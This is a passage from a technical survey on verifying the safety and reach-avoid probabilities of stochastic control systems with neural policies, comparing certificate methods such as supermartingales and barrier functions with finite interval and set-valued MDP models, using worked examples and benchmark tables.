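All three systems have random noise, but none has a neural policy. The car's steering angle, for instance, is constant apart from the noise. The car starts 0.95 from the nearest unsafe position and moves only 0.1 per step, with the first step parallel to that border, so it can't reach it in ten steps. Most of the missing 13% is therefore probably due to the method. Training and checking took a few hours per system, whereas the polynomial method took only minutes on the linear system.

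*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies linear bounds to continuous-time systems without noise. A control barrier function defines a set of states, and some choice of control can always keep the system inside that set. The main condition concerns how the function's value changes over time, so the method also needs linear bounds on the network's gradient. The regions are triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and the method splits them along their longest edge.

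This is also the most direct comparison with an SMT solver. On the same two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, the linear bounds needed 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the solver dReal needed 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two other networks, including one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that the linear bounds verified in 145 seconds. The slowest check with linear bounds took 36 minutes and about three million regions for a network with only two layers of 64 neurons, so the checking time depends on the system as well as the size of the network.

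### What each check can handle

| | SMT, Abate and colleagues | Linear bounds, Mathiesen and colleagues | Linear bounds, Vertovec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the certificate | Exact | Bounds, tighter after splitting | Bounds, tighter after splitting |
| Largest certificate tested | 4 neurons | 3 layers of 128 | Layers of 128, 256 and 128 |
| Dynamics | Random, jumps allowed | Random, continuous | No noise, continuous time |
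| Result if the proof fails | A violating state | A weaker probability bound | A violating state or a region to split |
| Neural policy in the tests | No | No | No |

Counterexamples from Z3 are genuine violations. dReal can handle functions such as tanh because it allows a small numerical tolerance. Its proofs are sound, but the tolerance means that a state it returns may not violate the condition. Vertovec and colleagues use linear bounds to refute the condition as well as to prove it. If even the most favourable linear estimate violates the condition at a state, the certificate does too, so the counterexample is genuine. If the bounds can neither prove nor refute the condition on a region, the method splits the region.

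Linear bounds look like the better choice for a neural policy, because CROWN can treat the policy and the dynamics as extra layers in front of the certificate. Mathiesen and colleagues explicitly include such closed-loop systems in their theory, but it is not yet known how loose the bounds become on them.

### Neural policies with noisy sensors

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, did test neural policies under random noise, although they checked the certificates with intervals and Lipschitz constants. Their four tasks are a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum, and two standard benchmarks, Tora and B1. The noise affects the sensors, so the policy receives x + δ instead of the true state x, and the next state is f(x, π(x + δ)). The policy is given and only the certificate is trained, unlike in the previous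 two sections, where both are trained together.

The tool first looks for a certificate that rules out unsafe states for every possible value of the noise. For the cart with noise of up to 0.01, it found no such certificate, although none of the simulated runs failed. A weaker requirement, which considers two consecutive states instead of one, was enough to prove safety. With stronger noise, the tool looks for a barrier function that bounds the probability of staying safe forever. Including the gap between this bound and the success rate in simulation in the training loss improved the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. Finding an ordinary certificate for a lower bound took 5 to 39 minutes.

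Zhi and colleagues also report upper bounds on the probability of staying safe, which would show how tight the lower bounds are. But no function can satisfy their stated conditions for an upper bound without a deadline. The function must be lower on the unsafe set than on the initial states, but it must also rise in expectation until the system enters the unsafe set. Their proof does not use the first requirement, and the theorem is correct without it, so the error may be only in the theorem's statement. The error does not affect the lower bounds.

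The published figures are averages over 10,000 initial states, not bounds for the worst one, and they concern safety alone.

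## Certificates for systems in continuous time

Most certificates so far are for systems that move in steps. A real pendulum moves continuously, and a proof about its state at every tenth of a second does not cover the moments in between.

### What happens between two steps

Suppose a point starts at 0 and only noise moves it, so that its position after t seconds is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance t. Positions of 2 and above are unsafe. In a model with one step per second, the probability that the point is unsafe after the first step is about 2.3%. The probability that it enters the unsafe set at some time during that second is exactly twice as high, because a path that reaches 2 is equally likely to end the second above or below it. A certificate for the stepped model could correctly prove that the failure probability for this second is at most 3%, while the actual probability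 is about 4.6%.

Shorter steps reduce the error slowly. *Stopped diffusion processes* (2007) corrects for missed exits by shrinking the allowed region by a margin proportional to the square root of the step length. Steps 100 times shorter therefore make the margin only ten times smaller. The correction improves an estimate but does not give a guaranteed bound.

Robot motion planners have the same problem. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, describe planned paths that cut the corner of an obstacle between two steps. If the steps are too short, planners that add up the collision probabilities of all steps overestimate the risk, because they count the same collision again at each step it lasts.

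### Drift, diffusion and the generator

A stochastic differential equation describes the motion at every instant:

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW

The drift b, which includes the effect of the policy's action, is the direction and speed of the motion without noise. The diffusion σ sets the strength of the noise. W is a Wiener process, whose change over a time h is normally distributed with variance h and independent of earlier changes. Over a short time h, the state therefore changes by about b·h + σ·√h·Z, where Z is a standard normal random number.

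In discrete time, the expected decrease condition compares V(x) with its expected value one step later. Continuous time has no next step, so the infinitesimal generator G takes its place. It is the rate at which the expected value of V changes:

GV(x) = limit of ( E[V(X(h))] − V(x) ) / h as h goes to 0

For a one-dimensional state, a second-order Taylor expansion gives a formula for this limit. If the state changes by d, V changes by about V′·d + ½V″·d². The mean of d is b·h and the mean of d² is about σ²·h, so

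GV(x) = b(x)·V′(x) + ½·σ(x)²·V″(x)

In several dimensions, each coordinate of the drift multiplies the matching first derivative, and the entries of the matrix σσᵀ multiply the second derivatives.

One of the two benchmarks in Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, is simple enough to work out by hand. It is a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, a process whose noise is proportional to the state. With the policy π(x) = −x, the equations are

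dX₁ = (−1.5·X₁ + X₂) dt + 0.2·X₁ dW₁
dX₂ = (−X₁ − 1.5·X₂) dt + 0.2·X₂ dW₂

(The 2025 paper prints the action with a minus sign, which would drive the state away from 0. Kong and colleagues print the version used here.)

The function V(x) = x₁² + x₂² has first derivatives 2x₁ and 2x₂, and both second derivatives are 2. The drift contributes 2x₁(−1.5x₁ + x₂) + 2x₂(−x₁ − 1.5x₂) = −3V, and the noise contributes ½(0.04x₁²·2 + 0.04x₂²·2) = 0.04V, so GV = −2.96V. V therefore falls in expectation everywhere except at the origin, and the calculation doesn't require averaging over any noise.

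### The reach-avoid rule

The rule of Neustroev and colleagues keeps the first three conditions of a RASM. V is nonnegative, at most 1 on the initial set and at least β on the unsafe set. It must also be twice continuously differentiable, and the decrease condition becomes

GV(x) ≤ −ζ for some ζ > 0, at every state outside the target with V(x) ≤ β

The reach-avoid probability is then at least 1 − 1/β. The proof follows the one for discrete time, with an integral over time in place of the sum over steps. Ville's inequality also holds in continuous time, where it bounds the probability that V ever reaches β, including at times between the steps of a discrete-time model.

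In the benchmark, both coordinates range from −100 to 100. The system starts with x₁ between 45 and 55 and x₂ between −55 and −45. The target is the square from −25 to 25, and states with x₁ ≤ −80 are unsafe. The function x₁² + x₂² is at most 6,050 on the initial set and at least 6,400 on the unsafe set. Dividing it by 6,050 gives β ≈ 1.058, which proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 5.5%. The 37th power of this scaled function still satisfies the decrease condition and has β ≈ 8, which proves at least 87.5%. The condition fails on the axes for the 38th and higher powers.

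The true probability must be very close to 1, since the system starts on the opposite side of the origin from the unsafe strip and its distance from the origin shrinks by almost 80% per second. The hand-made certificate depends only on that distance. A neural certificate can also take into account that the unsafe strip lies on only one side of the origin.

The conditions cover only a bounded region of states, and normally distributed noise can push a system out of it. Neustroev and colleagues consider only the region, which is justified if the system cannot leave. Kong and colleagues treat the edge of the region as unsafe, so a run that leaves counts as a failure and the bound stays valid.

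### What "stay" adds

Neustroev and colleagues also want the system to remain in the target after it arrives. They add two lower levels, α < β′ < 1, and require V to exceed β′ everywhere outside the target. V must also keep decreasing within the target wherever it is above α. They prove that once V has fallen to α, the system stays in the target forever with probability at least 1 − α/β′.

This conclusion does not follow from the conditions. They allow V to rise in expectation where it is below α, so a run can climb back towards β′ repeatedly, and the bound 1 − α/β′ applies to only one climb. The conclusion can't be true for the paper's other benchmark, a pendulum under constant noise, because such noise eventually pushes the pendulum out of any bounded target. The pendulum doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. The argument does work if V never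 rises in expectation below α either, as with x₁² + x₂² above. The reach-avoid bound is unaffected.

### Bounding a network's derivatives

A certificate network needs smooth activation functions such as tanh, softplus or the sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), because max(0, z) has a corner at z = 0 and no second derivative there. The chain rule gives the network's first and second derivatives in terms of its weights and the derivatives of its activations. These formulas can be computed layer by layer, so a verifier can propagate a box of states through them as it does through the network.

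Consider V(x) = s(2x) for x between 0 and 1. The sigmoid has the derivatives s′ = s(1 − s) and s″ = (1 − 2s)·s′, so V′ = 2s′ and V″ = 4s″. Plain interval arithmetic gives these bounds:

| | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| V′ | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| V″ | −1.34 to 0 | −0.38 to 0 |

The bounds get looser with each derivative because s appears several times in the formulas. To bound GV, the verifier multiplies these intervals by intervals for the drift (which includes the policy network) and the squared diffusion. Neustroev and colleagues found that the bounds on GV were much looser than those on V and often failed at first. Their verifier splits each failing cell in half along every dimension and tries again, up to five times for the pendulum.

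(According to the paper, the verifier tests a cell only if its upper bound on V is at most β. A cell where V lies partly below β and partly above also contains states that need checking, so a sound test has to include it.)

### The 2025 experiments

Training uses sampled states, as in the discrete-time loop, with a check after every 1,000 rounds. The training target is β = 40, which would prove a reach-avoid probability of 97.5%. The required probability is only 90%, and the margin leaves room for loose bounds.

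The pendulum starts near its lowest point and has to reach the upper half of its circle at low speed. The policy has two hidden layers of 64 units and was trained on a pendulum without noise. The task is not very demanding, since the motor's maximum torque is about eight times the largest torque from gravity.

The method certified both benchmarks at 90% on a laptop. A run needed about 3 checks for the pendulum, which averaged 15 seconds each, and about 11 for the geometric Brownian motion, which averaged 21 seconds each. The policies stayed fixed throughout, so these results certify a given policy, unlike the discrete-time reach-avoid results.

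### Imposing the conditions during training

The bound-based loss of Kong and colleagues removes the division between learner and verifier. It works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and express the guaranteed bounds on V and GV for each cell as formulas in the network's weights.
2. Add up the amounts by which these bounds violate the conditions. For example, a cell outside the target where the upper bound on GV is 0.3 adds 0.3 plus a small margin.
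3. Change the weights by gradient descent to reduce the total. If it reaches 0, the conditions hold at every state and training is finished.

Gradient descent can reduce a cell's contribution to the loss by making V fall faster there, or by making the network smoother, which tightens the bounds. Training therefore tends to produce certificates that are easy to verify, without a separate penalty on Lipschitz constants. It doesn't need counterexamples, because each failing cell already contributes to the loss.

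The cells still have to be small enough, so at regular intervals the algorithm splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a comfortable margin. Kong and colleagues prove that if a network strictly satisfies the conditions, its loss goes to 0 as the cells shrink, provided that the bounds become exact in the limit. They do not prove that gradient descent will find such a network. If the computing budget runs out before the algorithm succeeds, it returns "UNSAT", but this only means that the search failed.

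The policy can be trained in the same way. It affects only GV, through the drift, so the gradient of the same loss shows how to change the policy's weights as well as the certificate's. Both networks usually start from ordinary training on samples. Kong and colleagues obtained a policy and a certificate for a reach-avoid probability of 95% on four systems:

| System | Dimensions | Policy | Time | Cells |
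|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 hidden units | 5 minutes | 3,944 |
| Geometric Brownian motion, target away from the origin | 2 | 16 hidden units | 6 minutes | 1,681 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | linear | 3.9 hours | 68,502 |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 64 hidden units | 22.8 hours | 167,411 |

The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos. The XV-15 must go from slow flight, with its rotors tilted about 60 degrees, to fast forward flight. All simulated runs of the four trained policies succeeded, so the 95% is again only a threshold.

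### From two dimensions to five

Kong and colleagues also compared their method with the 2025 method on fixed policies, after removing the "stay" conditions from the older code. All the completed runs proved a reach-avoid probability of 95%.

| System | Neustroev and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 129 s, 49,306 cells | 423 s, 9,227 cells |
| Geometric Brownian motion, 2 dimensions | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
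| Same, 3 dimensions | out of memory at 434,186 cells | 11 minutes, 7,319 cells |
| Same, 4 dimensions | not tried | 71 minutes, 61,228 cells |
| Same, 5 dimensions | not tried | 32 hours, 342,208 cells |

The newer method needs far fewer cells than the older one, but it was three times slower on the pendulum. Its advantage is clearest from three dimensions upwards, where the older method ran out of memory. The five-dimensional system took 27 times as long as the four-dimensional one, and at that rate a six-dimensional system would take over a month.

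These systems are also favourable because their underlying motion doesn't become less stable as the dimension grows. Applying the generator to V, the sum of the squared coordinates, gives −2.96V in any number of dimensions. The 23 hours needed for the three-dimensional aircraft are a sign that the method might reach its limit at a lower dimension on less regular systems.

For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues offer a variant without cells. It fixes all but the last layer of a trained certificate network. Because V and GV are linear in that layer's weights, a linear program can find weights that maximize β while satisfying the conditions at a million sampled states. In ten dimensions, this took 94 seconds and gave 1 − 1/β = 99.9994%. With near certainty, a randomly sampled state violates the conditions with probability at most 0.013%.

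In ten dimensions, an exception with such a small share of the volume can be a cube about 40% as wide as the whole state space, which is wider than the target. Every run might pass through it. The 99.9994% is therefore a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability only if the conditions also hold there.

### When a certificate exists

A search for a certificate can fail because no certificate exists. Xue (2026) proves in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* that a polynomial certificate exists whenever the reach-avoid probability is strictly above the threshold from every initial state. The certificate satisfies a somewhat different rule, in which the function is high at the target and low at the edge of the safe set.

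The proof starts from a discounted probability v(x), in which a success after time t counts as e^(−αt). Outside the target, v satisfies Gv = αv. It never exceeds the true probability, but comes as close to it as needed when α is small enough. Since v is smooth, a polynomial can approximate it and its first two derivatives closely enough to keep the inequalities true. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves a similar result for staying safe until a deadline, with a certificate that also depends on time.

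Both theorems require noise in every direction at every relevant state. Neither 2025 benchmark meets this condition, because the pendulum's noise acts only on its speed, and the noise in each coordinate of the geometric Brownian motion is zero when that coordinate is zero. Xue also gives a search procedure that eventually finds the polynomial, but the procedure requires polynomial dynamics, which rules out a policy with tanh units.

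### What continuous time makes easier and harder

The generator makes a grid over the noise unnecessary because the verifier needs only the drift, the diffusion and the derivatives of V at the current state, even though the noise is unbounded.

In exchange, the certificate has to be smooth and the verifier has to bound its second derivatives, and most of the looseness comes from these bounds. The rules here also assume continuous paths, so they don't cover impacts or other sudden jumps. The equation assumes that the policy reacts at every instant, but a digital controller measures the state at intervals and holds its action in between, so for such a controller the continuous-time proof, too, is about an idealised system.

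Continuous-time methods remain largely untested at high probability thresholds. The highest fully guaranteed bound in these experiments is 95%, compared with 99.9999% in discrete time. This may be partly because neither continuous-time method trains U, the logarithm of the certificate. The calculation would be simple. For a one-dimensional state, exp(U) decreases in expectation wherever GU + ½(σU′)² is negative, and the term added to GU contains only a first derivative.

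## The case for building and checking a finite model

A search for a certificate can end with the answer "unknown", leaving the user unsure whether the policy or the search is at fault. Checking a finite model always gives a lower and an upper bound on the reach-avoid probability for every region of the state space. The policy meets the threshold p if the lower bound is at least p for every initial region. It does not meet the threshold if the upper bound is below p for any region that contains an initial state. If p lies between the bounds, the user can still see how much is undecided and where.

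### The exact solution for six states

The six-state system is already finite, so no bounds are necessary. Let P(x) be the probability of reaching state 0 safely from state x. Then P(0) = 1, P(5) = 0 and

P(1) = 2/3 + 1/3·P(2)
P(2) = 2/3·P(1) + 1/3·P(3)
P(3) = 2/3·P(2) + 1/3·P(4)
P(4) = 2/3·P(3)

The solution is P(1) = 30/31, P(2) = 28/31, P(3) = 24/31 and P(4) = 16/31. The certificates found earlier for this system proved lower bounds between 0.80 and 0.965 for state 1.

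The same model also gives the probability of reaching the target within three steps, which is 22/27. If state 3 becomes unsafe too, the reach-avoid probability from state 1 drops to 6/7. Changing the unsafe set in the finite model only changes the equations to solve, whereas the certificate approach usually requires a new certificate.

More complicated tasks, such as visiting one place and then another, become reach-avoid problems if the state also records what the system has done so far. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, therefore presents finite models as a way to verify complex specifications in general. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes existing software for this: the tool MOSAIC turns a neural controller and its environment into an MDP or interval MDP, and the model checker PRISM then checks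 properties written in a probabilistic logic. However, the model's regions may be too coarse to answer a question that nobody considered when choosing them.

### From a continuous system to an interval MDP

For a continuous system with a neural policy, the construction has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into regions. A region counts as part of the target only if it lies entirely inside the target, and as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. This keeps the lower bound valid. (The upper bound needs the opposite rule, unless the borders of the regions follow those of the two sets.)
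2. Bound the policy's outputs on each region, for instance with interval bound propagation.
3. Divide the noise into cells of known probability. For each region and noise cell, compute a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Bound the probability of moving from one region to another. The lower bound is the total probability of the noise cells whose next states all lie inside the second region. The upper bound also includes the cells whose next states only partly overlap it.

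Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, use the last two steps for systems with a finite list of actions.

The halving system x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + ω(t) has the target −1 to 1 and noise between −0.1 and 0.1. If the noise is split into four equal cells, the next states from the region 2 to 2.5 lie between 0.9 and 1.2, 0.95 and 1.25, 1 and 1.3, or 1.05 and 1.35, depending on the cell. The last two sets lie inside the region from 1 to 1.5, while the first two overlap both that region and the target. The probability of moving to the target is therefore between 0 and 1/2, and that of moving to the region from 1 to 1.5 is between 1/2 and 1. These intervals cannot be narrower, because the chance of entering the target is about 1/2 from a state just above 2 and 0 from 2.5.

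### Value iteration against the worst case

An interval MDP leaves open which probabilities apply at each step. To get a lower bound, the calculation assumes the worst possible choice every time, as if an opponent made it. It starts with the value 1 for target regions and 0 for all others, and repeats

P_low(k+1, s) = min Σ q(r)·P_low(k, r)

for every region s outside the target and the unsafe set. The sum runs over the possible next regions r, and the minimum over all distributions q that respect the intervals. The real system's probabilities are always among these distributions, so it can't do worse than the bound.

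The minimum is easy to find by giving each next region its lowest allowed probability, then assigning the rest to the regions in order of increasing value, up to each region's upper limit. After k rounds, this gives a lower bound on the probability of arriving within k steps. As k grows, the bound rises to a lower bound on the probability of ever arriving. Using the maximum instead of the minimum gives an upper bound in the limit.

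Suppose we know only that the probability of moving up in the six-state system is between 0.30 and 0.36. Moving up always reduces the chance of success, so the worst case is 0.36 in every state. The value for state 1 is 0.64 after one round, 0.787 after three and 0.855 after five, and it converges to 0.954. With 0.30 in every state, the limit is 0.980. The reach-avoid probability is therefore between about 0.954 and 0.980, which proves a threshold of 0.95 and rules out 0.99, but leaves 0.97 undecided.

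The method can also choose the policy. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) looks for the policy with the highest worst-case probability of success, and *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) does so for reach-avoid tasks with or without a deadline.

### Why a neural policy makes the bounds loose

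The bounds on the policy's outputs do not record which action belongs to which state. In the halving system, suppose the dynamics are x + u + ω and the policy is u = −0.5x. On the region from 2 to 2.5, u lies between −1.25 and −1. If the verifier adds the ranges of x and u and ignores the dependence between them, it computes a range of 0.75 to 1.5 for x + u, although the true range is 1 to 1.25. All four sets of next states now overlap both the target and the region above it, and none lies entirely in either. The verifier therefore obtains only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 for both transition probabilities.

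Linear bounds such as CROWN's can preserve some of this dependence. They are exact for this policy but looser for a network with many neurons that switch on or off within the region.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) studies aircraft collision-avoidance networks that choose from a short list of actions, and distinguishes two sources of error in the finite model. First, if the network chooses "up" in one corner of a region and "right" elsewhere in it, the model has to allow both actions throughout the region and assume the worse one. Second, the model assumes that every state in the region moves to the worst region that any of them could reach.

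The first error occurs only in regions where the network's choice of action changes. Katz and colleagues therefore start with one large region and use a neural network verifier to find which actions the network can choose in it. If there are several, they split the region and repeat the check on the parts, down to a minimum size. The verifier is slow, so one version of the method first runs the network at the region's corners. If the network chooses different actions at two corners, the region needs splitting and the verifier isn't necessary.

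### What splitting a region achieves

Without a deadline, a coarse region can make the lower bound useless. Suppose the halving system has a region from 1 to 2.5. From 2.5, the next state is between 1.15 and 1.35, which is still in this region. The model doesn't record that the state has moved closer to the target, so in the worst case the state stays in the region forever and the lower bound is 0. If we split the region at 1.5, every state in the upper part moves to the lower part or the target, and every state in the lower part moves to the target, so the lower bound is 1.

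Splitting also narrows intervals that are too wide. Suppose each state from 1 to 4 in the six-state system stands for a region of width 1, and each move shifts the real state by exactly 1, so it keeps its position within the region. From the left edge to the right edge, the probability of moving up rises from 0.30 to 0.36 in regions 1 and 3, and falls from 0.36 to 0.30 in regions 2 and 4.

The unsplit model has the interval from 0.30 to 0.36 everywhere, and its worst case uses 0.36 in every region. No real run has a probability of 0.36 in two neighbouring regions, but the model can't express this. Dividing each region into equal parts gives the following bounds, which hold for all starting points in region 1:

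| Parts per region | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.954 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.973 |
| True range | 0.968 | 0.971 |

This example is favourable because a run always stays in the same part of each region. Usually the next states are spread over several parts, and the worst case is taken over all of them.

### Policies that choose actions at random

Some neural policies output a probability for each action and sample an action from those probabilities. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) built interval MDPs for three such policies, in environments with no other randomness. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

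For each region, they used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to find the highest and lowest value of every output neuron. The softmax function turns these values into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. An action is most likely if its own output is at its highest and the others are at their lowest. (The formula in the paper uses 1 minus the lowest value for the other outputs, which does not always give a valid bound and is presumably a misprint.)

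Suppose the output for braking is between 0 and 1, and the output for accelerating is between −1 and 0. The probability of braking is then between 0.50 and 0.88. But if the braking output is always exactly 1 higher than the accelerating output, the true probability is 0.73 throughout the region. Bacci and Parker therefore split a region until no action's probability could vary by more than a chosen limit.

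In one of their tasks, a car follows another and must not run into it. The table gives upper bounds on the probability of a collision within seven steps. The four rows differ only in how the model is built. Merging means reusing an earlier region if a new one lies inside it.

| Shape of regions | Limit on variation | Merging | States in the model | Bound on collision | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
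| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 62% | 29 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 10,702 | 8.4% | 85 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 4.0% | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |

The bound of 62% was therefore almost entirely due to the coarse model. For a pendulum, the bound on the probability of failure within six steps was 5.7% and took over an hour to compute. For a bouncing ball, the method proved that failure within 20 steps was impossible. These horizons were usually the longest the method could handle in three hours, and most of that time went into building the model. The method gave only upper bounds on the probability of failure, so it could not show that a policy was bad.

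### Lower and upper bounds without a deadline

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removed both restrictions, but only for systems whose state consists of whole numbers. These systems are finite but have far too many states to list. The question is how likely the system is to ever reach an unsafe state from the worst starting state. The policies are networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

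Their regions come from yes-or-no statements such as "x + y is at most 1". States that give the same answers to all the statements belong to the same region. The method starts with a single statement, which says whether the state is unsafe, and then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the highest probability of failure in the finite model. This is an upper bound for the real system.
2. If it is too high, collect the most likely paths to failure and use an SMT solver to check whether the real system, with this policy, can follow them from a common starting state.
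3. If it can, the total probability of these paths is a lower bound on failure. If not, add statements that separate the states the model had wrongly treated as alike.

With a 12-hour time limit, the method narrowed the bounds to within five percentage points in 16 of 32 cases. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Probability of failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 4 blocks | 16 | 37% to 41% | 18 seconds |
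| Stacking 4 blocks | 32 | 25% to 27% | 33 seconds |
| Stacking 4 blocks | 64 | 17% to 19% | 2.1 hours |
| Stacking 6 blocks | 32 | 27% to 30% | 4 hours |
| Stacking 8 blocks | 32 | 95% to 100% | 8.7 hours |
| Transporting packages | 32 | 10% to 100% | stopped at the limit |

In 10 of the 16 completed cases, the policy fails with probability at least 95%, which a certificate search could not have established. But none of the completed cases involved a policy that is nearly always safe, so the experiments do not show how well the method would prove a high threshold.

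Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Only Storm solved any of the problems. It solved one in 180 seconds, and the new method took less than 80 seconds on the same problem. The mature algorithms therefore help only once another tool has reduced the neural policy to a small enough model.

### Tighter models for the same regions

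Intervals lose information even when each is as narrow as possible. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example with six neighbouring regions and five noise cells of probability 1/5 each. The first noise cell leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to region 5 or 6. An interval MDP only records that the probability is at most 1/5 for regions 1 and 6 and at most 2/5 for each of the others. These bounds permit a distribution that never leads to region 5 or 6, although the fifth noise cell always does.

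Their alternative, a set-valued MDP, keeps the noise cells separate. For each cell, the worst case chooses one of the regions that the cell can lead to, and the model averages over the cells:

P_low(k+1, s) = Σ P(c) · min P_low(k, r)

Here P(c) is the probability of noise cell c, and the minimum is over the regions r that c can lead to. Katz and colleagues had already used a rule of the same form for a finite number of outcomes.

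Suppose the success probabilities in the six regions are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The interval MDP then gives bounds of 0.62 to 0.88 for the region the system is coming from, and the set-valued MDP gives 0.70 to 0.80. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued MDP's bounds are never looser than the interval MDP's for the same regions and noise cells.

They compared the models on two simulated vehicles and a temperature control task. The table gives the average gap between the upper and lower bounds for the finest division tested, with total computing time in brackets.

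| System | Regions | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 dimensions | 5,626 | 0.048 (19 min) | 0.020 (5 min) |
| Vehicle, 3 dimensions | 27,001 | 0.497 (13 min) | 0.260 (28 min) |
| Temperature in 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 (2 min) | 0.021 (7 min) |

The bounds for the three-dimensional vehicle are still loose. The average lower bound rose from 0.48 to 0.71, but about 90% of simulated runs succeeded.

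None of these systems has a neural policy. The method chose the vehicles' actions, and the temperature controller was a fixed table that had to keep the rooms within a safe range for 15 steps. A neural policy would enlarge the sets of next states, which the set-valued model cannot undo. Gracia and Lahijanian also describe certificates as more conservative than finite models, but that comparison depends on the theory linking the two methods.

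### Checking the model checker with local inequalities

Model checkers are complicated programs and can give wrong answers. They may contain bugs or unsound shortcuts, and most round numbers at every step. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model checker can output a proof of its answer that a much simpler program can check.

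For a Markov chain, the proof of an upper bound is a stochastic barrier function v with the target in place of the unsafe set. The function takes values between 0 and 1 and equals 1 on the target. At every other state s, v(s) must be at least the average of v over the next states.

For a lower bound, v(s) must be at most this average, but v = 1 satisfies this even for a system that never moves. The proof therefore includes a second number r(s) that bounds the distance to the target. It is 0 on the target. Outside the target, r(s) must be at least 1 more than the smallest r among the possible next states, and v(s) may be positive only if r(s) is finite. In an MDP, the conditions must also account for the choice of actions.

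For the six-state system, these numbers prove that the probability from state 1 is between 0.96 and 0.97:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v for the upper bound | 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0 |
| v for the lower bound | 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ∞ |

At state 2, for example, the average for the lower bound is 2/3 × 0.96 + 1/3 × 0.76, or about 0.893, which is at least 0.89. Rounding the exact solution down to two decimals would give 0.96, 0.90, 0.77 and 0.51. These are all true lower bounds, but they are not a valid proof, because the average at state 2 would be about 0.897, which is less than v(2) = 0.90.

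A RASM V proves its bound, 1 − (1 − p)·V(x), in the same way. V falls in expectation, so the bound rises in expectation, as v does in a proof of a lower bound, and r corresponds to the RASM's fixed decrease ε. Chatterjee and colleagues include supermartingales among the methods that follow the same induction principle. But because r is separate from v, the finite proof can use the exact values 30/31, 28/31, 24/31 and 16/31 as v, whereas the bound from a RASM for the six-state system can get arbitrarily close to 30/31 but cannot reach it.

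Chatterjee and colleagues added these proofs to Storm and wrote a checker that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a system for computer-checked mathematics. They computed v either exactly or with interval iteration, which runs value iteration up from 0 and down from 1. With ordinary rounding, interval iteration produced many invalid proofs. More of the proofs were valid when it always rounded in the safe direction and moved only part of the way to the new value in each step. Together, the exact method and the best version of interval iteration certified 396 of 447 test problems.

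Producing a proof usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models with more than ten million. The verified checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states. Checking the proofs also helped the developers find bugs in their code.

These proofs are for MDPs with exact probabilities. One can rewrite an interval MDP in this form by treating each extreme choice of probabilities as an action, though there may be very many such choices. The six-state system has only two per state, 0.30 and 0.36. For a neural policy, the proof would start from the finished finite model, so the checker would still accept the result if a program had computed the bounds on the network's outputs incorrectly.

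## Which method gives the tighter probability bound

Researchers who use supermartingale certificates and those who use finite models each consider the other group's bounds loose. Žikelić and colleagues object that a finite model's error accumulates with every time step, which limits the approach to fixed, finite horizons. Laurenti and Lahijanian argue that barrier functions are looser because a finite model's bounds approach the true probability as the grid gets finer, while barrier functions have no such guarantee in general. Each criticism holds for only some of the methods it targets.

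### One recursion behind both methods

Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barrier functions and finite models approximate the same calculation. They consider the probability of staying safe until a deadline, which leaves out the question of arrival. Let F(k, x) be the probability that the system enters the unsafe set U within k steps from state x. It is 1 for every x in U. At all other states F(0, x) = 0, and for k ≥ 1

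F(k, x) = E[ F(k−1, x′) ]

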